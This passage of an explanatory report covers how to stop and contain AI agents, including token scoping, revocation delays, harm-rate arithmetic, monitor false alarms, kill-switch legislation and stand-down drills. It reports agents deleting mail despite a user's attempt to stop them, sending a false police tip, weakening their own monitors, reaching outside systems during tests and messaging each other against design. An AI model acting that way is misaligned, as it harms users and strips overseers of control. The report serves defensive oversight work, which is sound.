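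- **Shell as the user:** Build A, which runs on the home computer under the user's account, with a browser signed in to the mailbox.
- **Shell in a sandbox:** a virtual machine on the same computer, with no shared folders. It holds a `gmail.modify` token, and a proxy lets it contact only Gmail and the model's provider.
- **Broker with a scoped token:** Build B, which runs on a remote server. A credential broker holds the Gmail token and accepts only requests to read mail or apply labels from a fixed list.
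- **Read-only token with approval:** an agent that can read mail but only suggest changes. The user approves each change, and a separate program makes it with a token the agent can't use.

| | Shell as the user | Shell in a sandbox | Broker with a scoped token | Read-only token with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The user or the computer's administrator | The user or the computer's administrator | The broker's operator, or the user through Google | The user |
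| From where | The computer, or a remote login set up beforehand | The computer, or a remote login set up beforehand | Any device that can reach the broker or the Google account | Any device that can reach the approval page or the Google account |
| How soon | Usually within a second of a forced kill | Usually within a second of a forced kill | At the next request, if the broker checks each one | Changes stop when approvals stop, but reading continues until Google acts on a revocation |
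| What remains | Browser sessions, copied credentials and jobs on other computers | The Gmail token, until someone revokes it | The agent's process and the mail it has read | The agent's process, the mail it has read and changes already approved |
| Worst single action | Erase the user's files and any backups the account can change | Email private messages to a stranger | Mislabel up to 1,000 messages in one request | Leak a message, if it can contact other addresses |
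| Tasks it can no longer do | None that the user could do on that computer | Work with the user's own files and desktop programs | Send or discard mail, or use services the broker doesn't cover | Change anything while the user is away |

The times in the table start when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. The model's provider could also cut off any of the four, subject to the limits that apply to every model cutoff.

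The sandboxed version is the easiest to investigate, because the user can save the whole virtual machine and examine it later. The read-only version looks safest, but its approval step works only if the user reads what they approve. With several thousand newsletters to sort, most people would soon start approving suggestions in bulk.

### The case for broad access

Some software has no interface for other programs. If a club keeps its membership list in an old desktop application of this kind, there is no token to scope, and an agent can update the list only by using the application as a person would. This is becoming less of a problem as developers connect more software to agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories. But the count doesn't show how well the tools work, or whether one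 exists for the club's application.

Programming is hard to do with a fixed list of operations, because a coding agent may need to install a library, start a test server and read an error log, and nobody can predict all of this when the work begins. PORTICO's tests showed that closing permissions too early can leave such work unfinished.

A shell can also be much faster. To count the senders in an archive of 40,000 saved messages, an agent can write one script that finishes in seconds. Fetching the same messages through a mail service could take thousands of requests.

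Broad access also means fewer approval prompts. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who face repeated requests will approve broad increases in access to get on with their work. An agent that starts with narrow permissions may therefore end up with broad ones.

These are good reasons to give an agent a shell, but most of them don't require a shell under the user's own account. A coding agent can install and run any software in a virtual machine that the user later deletes. The desktop application is a harder case because the agent needs the real membership list. The user could give the agent a copy of the list, check the changes and then replace the original with the edited copy.

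### The case for narrow access

People and programs rarely use most of the permissions they hold. One vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Removing the unused ones would cause little disruption on an ordinary day, but a permission that nobody has used for a year may be essential in an emergency.

Narrow access limits an agent even when nobody is monitoring it, while a stop control helps only after someone has detected a problem. If the broker refuses every request to send mail, a malicious message can't make the assistant forward the user's invoices, whether or not a monitor notices the attempt.

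It also makes the agent's work easier to check. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did, intervene while it is working and contest the result. A broker that keeps its own log of each request makes all four easier.

The main drawback of a broker is that someone has to write its rules, keep its server running and update the rules when the task changes. For a job that takes one afternoon, this could take longer than the job itself, so a sandbox with a temporary token is more practical. A broker makes more sense for an assistant that will run every night for a year.

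### Are tokens always easier to control?

One narrow token is easier to control than a program with a shell if the service checks every request. The token at PocketOS wasn't easier to control, because someone had created it for managing domains but it could also delete the production database.

An agent with many tokens can be harder to cut off than one with a shell. If an agent has tokens for ten services and the operator needs two minutes to find and use each service's revocation control, the agent keeps its access to the last service for 20 minutes. If an agent has only a sandboxed shell, with no credentials and no way to start work elsewhere, the operator can cut it off with one command.

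Slow services make this worse. The agent loses its last access at the latest of these times:

```
time when the operator revokes token i + delay at service i
```

If nine of the services reject revoked tokens immediately and one accepts them for up to an hour, revoking the slow service's token first ends all access within 62 minutes, while revoking it last takes up to 80. The operator should still begin with any service where the agent could do serious harm quickly, even if ending all access then takes longer.

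Preparing for an incident saves more time than working quickly during one. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to security incidents, advises organizations to list each AI system's keys, roles, service accounts and delegation tokens in advance. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each agent an identity on the cloud platform it uses. An administrator can then revoke an agent's access through that platform, but must handle any tokens for outside services separately.

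### Is a local process always easy to kill?

A forced kill is almost instant, but someone has to be there to order it. If Build A begins deleting files at 11 p.m. and the user wakes at 7 a.m., it can keep deleting them for eight hours. Even though Summer Yue was awake and watching, her agent kept deleting mail while she ran to the computer.

The agent may also have started work elsewhere. If it has rented a server and copied a script there, the script will keep running even after the user kills every process on the home computer. To stop it, the user has to find the server and sign in to the hosting company, as with a remote agent.

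A time limit can stop an agent when no operator is there to do it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he favors credentials that expire, so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". An operating system can likewise end a process after an hour unless the user renews it. If the overnight deletion had started at 11 p.m., this limit would have ended it at midnight. It would also cut off a useful job that needed more than an hour, so the limit should match how long the task normally takes.

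### How fast the harm comes

A stop can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the share that a stop prevents depends on the exposure window, *W*, and the time the agent would need to do all the harm it can, *T*:

```
share prevented = 1 - W/T    if W is shorter than T
                = 0          otherwise
```

Suppose Build B mislabels a mailbox of 40,000 messages at two requests a second. The user takes ten minutes to notice and five to decide, and the revocation takes effect 30 seconds later, so *W* is 15.5 minutes.

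| How the agent changes labels | Time to change all 40,000 | Changed before the stop | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message per request | About 5.5 hours | 1,860 | 95% |
| 1,000 messages per request | 20 seconds | 40,000 | None |
| Up to 500 messages in any hour, enforced by the broker | About 80 hours | At most 500 | 99% |

Revocation prevents nearly all the harm when an agent changes one message at a time. If the agent works in batches, it finishes before anyone notices, so faster revocation wouldn't help. Revocation is therefore worth improving for tasks where harm builds up slowly, but only a limit set beforehand can prevent harm that is complete before the exposure window ends.

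The broker's hourly limit shows how the two work together. It slows the agent enough for a person to stop it, though it doesn't prevent mislabeling.

*T* should end when the harm becomes permanent. An agent might trash a whole mailbox in under a minute, but the user has 30 days to restore the messages, whereas a sent email is permanent immediately. So it is reasonable to let the assistant trash newsletters while somebody checks the trash every week, but to require approval before it sends anything. Delays such as Railway's 48-hour hold work by lengthening *T*.

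An agent can do all its harm with a single message. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that nobody detected for 72 days. Stopping the model a minute later could have prevented further messages but not that one. The commentary uses the case to argue for keeping logs longer, which would help an investigation, but blocking messages to outside parties would have prevented the tip.

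The formula assumes a steady rate. This is optimistic when an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker will probably take the most valuable data first. Several agents working together also shorten *T*. Ten agents with separate 500-message limits could change 5,000 messages in an hour, so the broker should apply one limit to the whole group.

### When a control fails

A broker, monitor or approval service will sometimes go down, so its designer has to decide whether it should fail closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, or let the agent continue without it.

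The better choice depends on whether wrongly blocking the agent or wrongly letting it act would do more harm. If the mailbox assistant's broker fails, it should deny every request, because the newsletters can wait until morning. But suddenly stopping an agent that helps a hospital check prescriptions could delay treatment. It may be safest to let that agent keep reading and warning staff but block it from changing any records, or to have a simpler backup system take over.

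A control can also fail without anybody noticing. A monitor that has crashed produces no alerts, just like a working monitor that finds nothing wrong. The harness should therefore require a regular signal that the monitor is working and stop risky actions when the signal is missing.

False alarms are another kind of failure. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

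```
correct alarms = 9
false alarms   = 1% of 9,990 = about 100
```

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct, even though the monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless tasks. If each false alarm wastes 20 minutes of work, the company loses about 33 hours a day. Automatic stops are still worthwhile if a correct stop prevents, on average, more than about 11 times the harm that a false stop causes.

The company can improve this balance by pausing flagged agents instead of killing them. A pause is less disruptive if the alarm is false, and it still gives a person time to investigate. The company can also reserve automatic stops for tasks where the harm would be severe.

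Stopping too many agents also causes problems. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organizations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. Saul recommends deciding beforehand what staff can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The plan should also name who gives the order to stop an agent. IT Brew raises this question for agents built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might be responsible.

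### What laws and guidance cover

Some official texts on stopping AI systems cover the model and its provider, while others cover how an organization uses an agent or what the agent can access.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

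The mailbox assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applications would. That agent's provider couldn't rely on a forced kill if it left half the applicants with rejection letters and the rest with no decision. Article 14 doesn't specify which credentials the agent may hold.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require AI model providers to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the provider earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

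Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a provider to act after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no switch of its own, so the provider would carry out the order. The provider would then have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, technical data or an inspection. Verification is sensible because a service can acknowledge a revocation without enforcing it. A provider could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. A provider that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

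An order to suspend a user's account would have the same limits as any other model cutoff. The department would also have to consult other officials before issuing one, so this power suits harm that builds up over hours or days.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill may therefore not have covered the event that drew attention to it. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

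Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act also concerns models. It would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The House bill partly addresses his concern. It directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and lists moving to a backup system as a possible measure.

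There is more about access in government guidance. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating agents. The guidance's title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

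The guide recommends least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the guide's advice to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

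The guide is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed. If a stranger's email tricks the mailbox assistant into forwarding invoices, the forwarding counts as instructed and falls outside this definition. The user would still need the same controls to stop it.

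The Mitiga co-founder criticizes the guide for recommending monitoring of the model, harness, host and network but not OAuth grants or API tokens. The gap matters because a stolen token may leave no trace on the agent's computer. The guide does recommend limiting access and, according to ExecutiveGov, refers readers to a federal report on protecting identity tokens.

NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April with Australia's cyber security agency and others. The guidance warns against giving an agent more access than its task needs and recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. Under that advice, a new mailbox assistant would start by suggesting labels and be allowed to apply them later.

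### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an organization can stop its agents. Homeland Security News Wire argues that agents should have no system access until the organization is sure they will obey an order to stop. A drill can't test revoking access that an agent doesn't have, so the organization should first run the drill with test accounts that have the same kinds of permission as the real ones.

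For the mailbox assistant, the operator could fill a test mailbox, start a long sorting job and order a stop partway through. The operator should write down the time limit for each check beforehand, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

| What the drill tests | How to test it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Have the agent start a script and schedule another before the stop | Both end or never start, even after the computer restarts |
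| Access | Keep a copy of every token and try it after the stop | Every service refuses it within the time limit |
| Delayed work | Have the agent queue a harmless change just before the stop | The change never takes effect |
| Teamwork | Give several agents parts of one job, then stop the job | Every agent on the job stops, and unrelated agents keep working |
| A failed control | Turn off the monitor or broker during a run | The agent loses the permissions that the plan says it should lose |
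| An absent operator | Order the stop at night, through the person on duty | That person can stop the agent without help |

Testing several agents together matters because they can do things that none of them did when tested alone. At OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Evidence for a pass should come from outside the agent. If the agent reports that it has stopped, the operator should still check the mail service's log for later requests. The Mitiga commentary also recommends treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim, because some agents have weakened their own monitors.

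One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop will work. If the drills are independent and the chance of failure stays the same, 20 passes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 14% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 passes in a row, so an operator who needs to show this has to automate most of the drills. The count starts again after any important change to the agent or its permissions.

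The October guide recommends checking the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls after a real stop, before restarting any agents. It also advises organizations to have both people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them, but to use AI systems only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

A drill can cause an incident if the test environment isn't isolated. According to the Mitiga commentary, Anthropic's models reached outside systems during evaluations because a misunderstanding with a partner left test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Before a drill begins, someone should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the connection fails.
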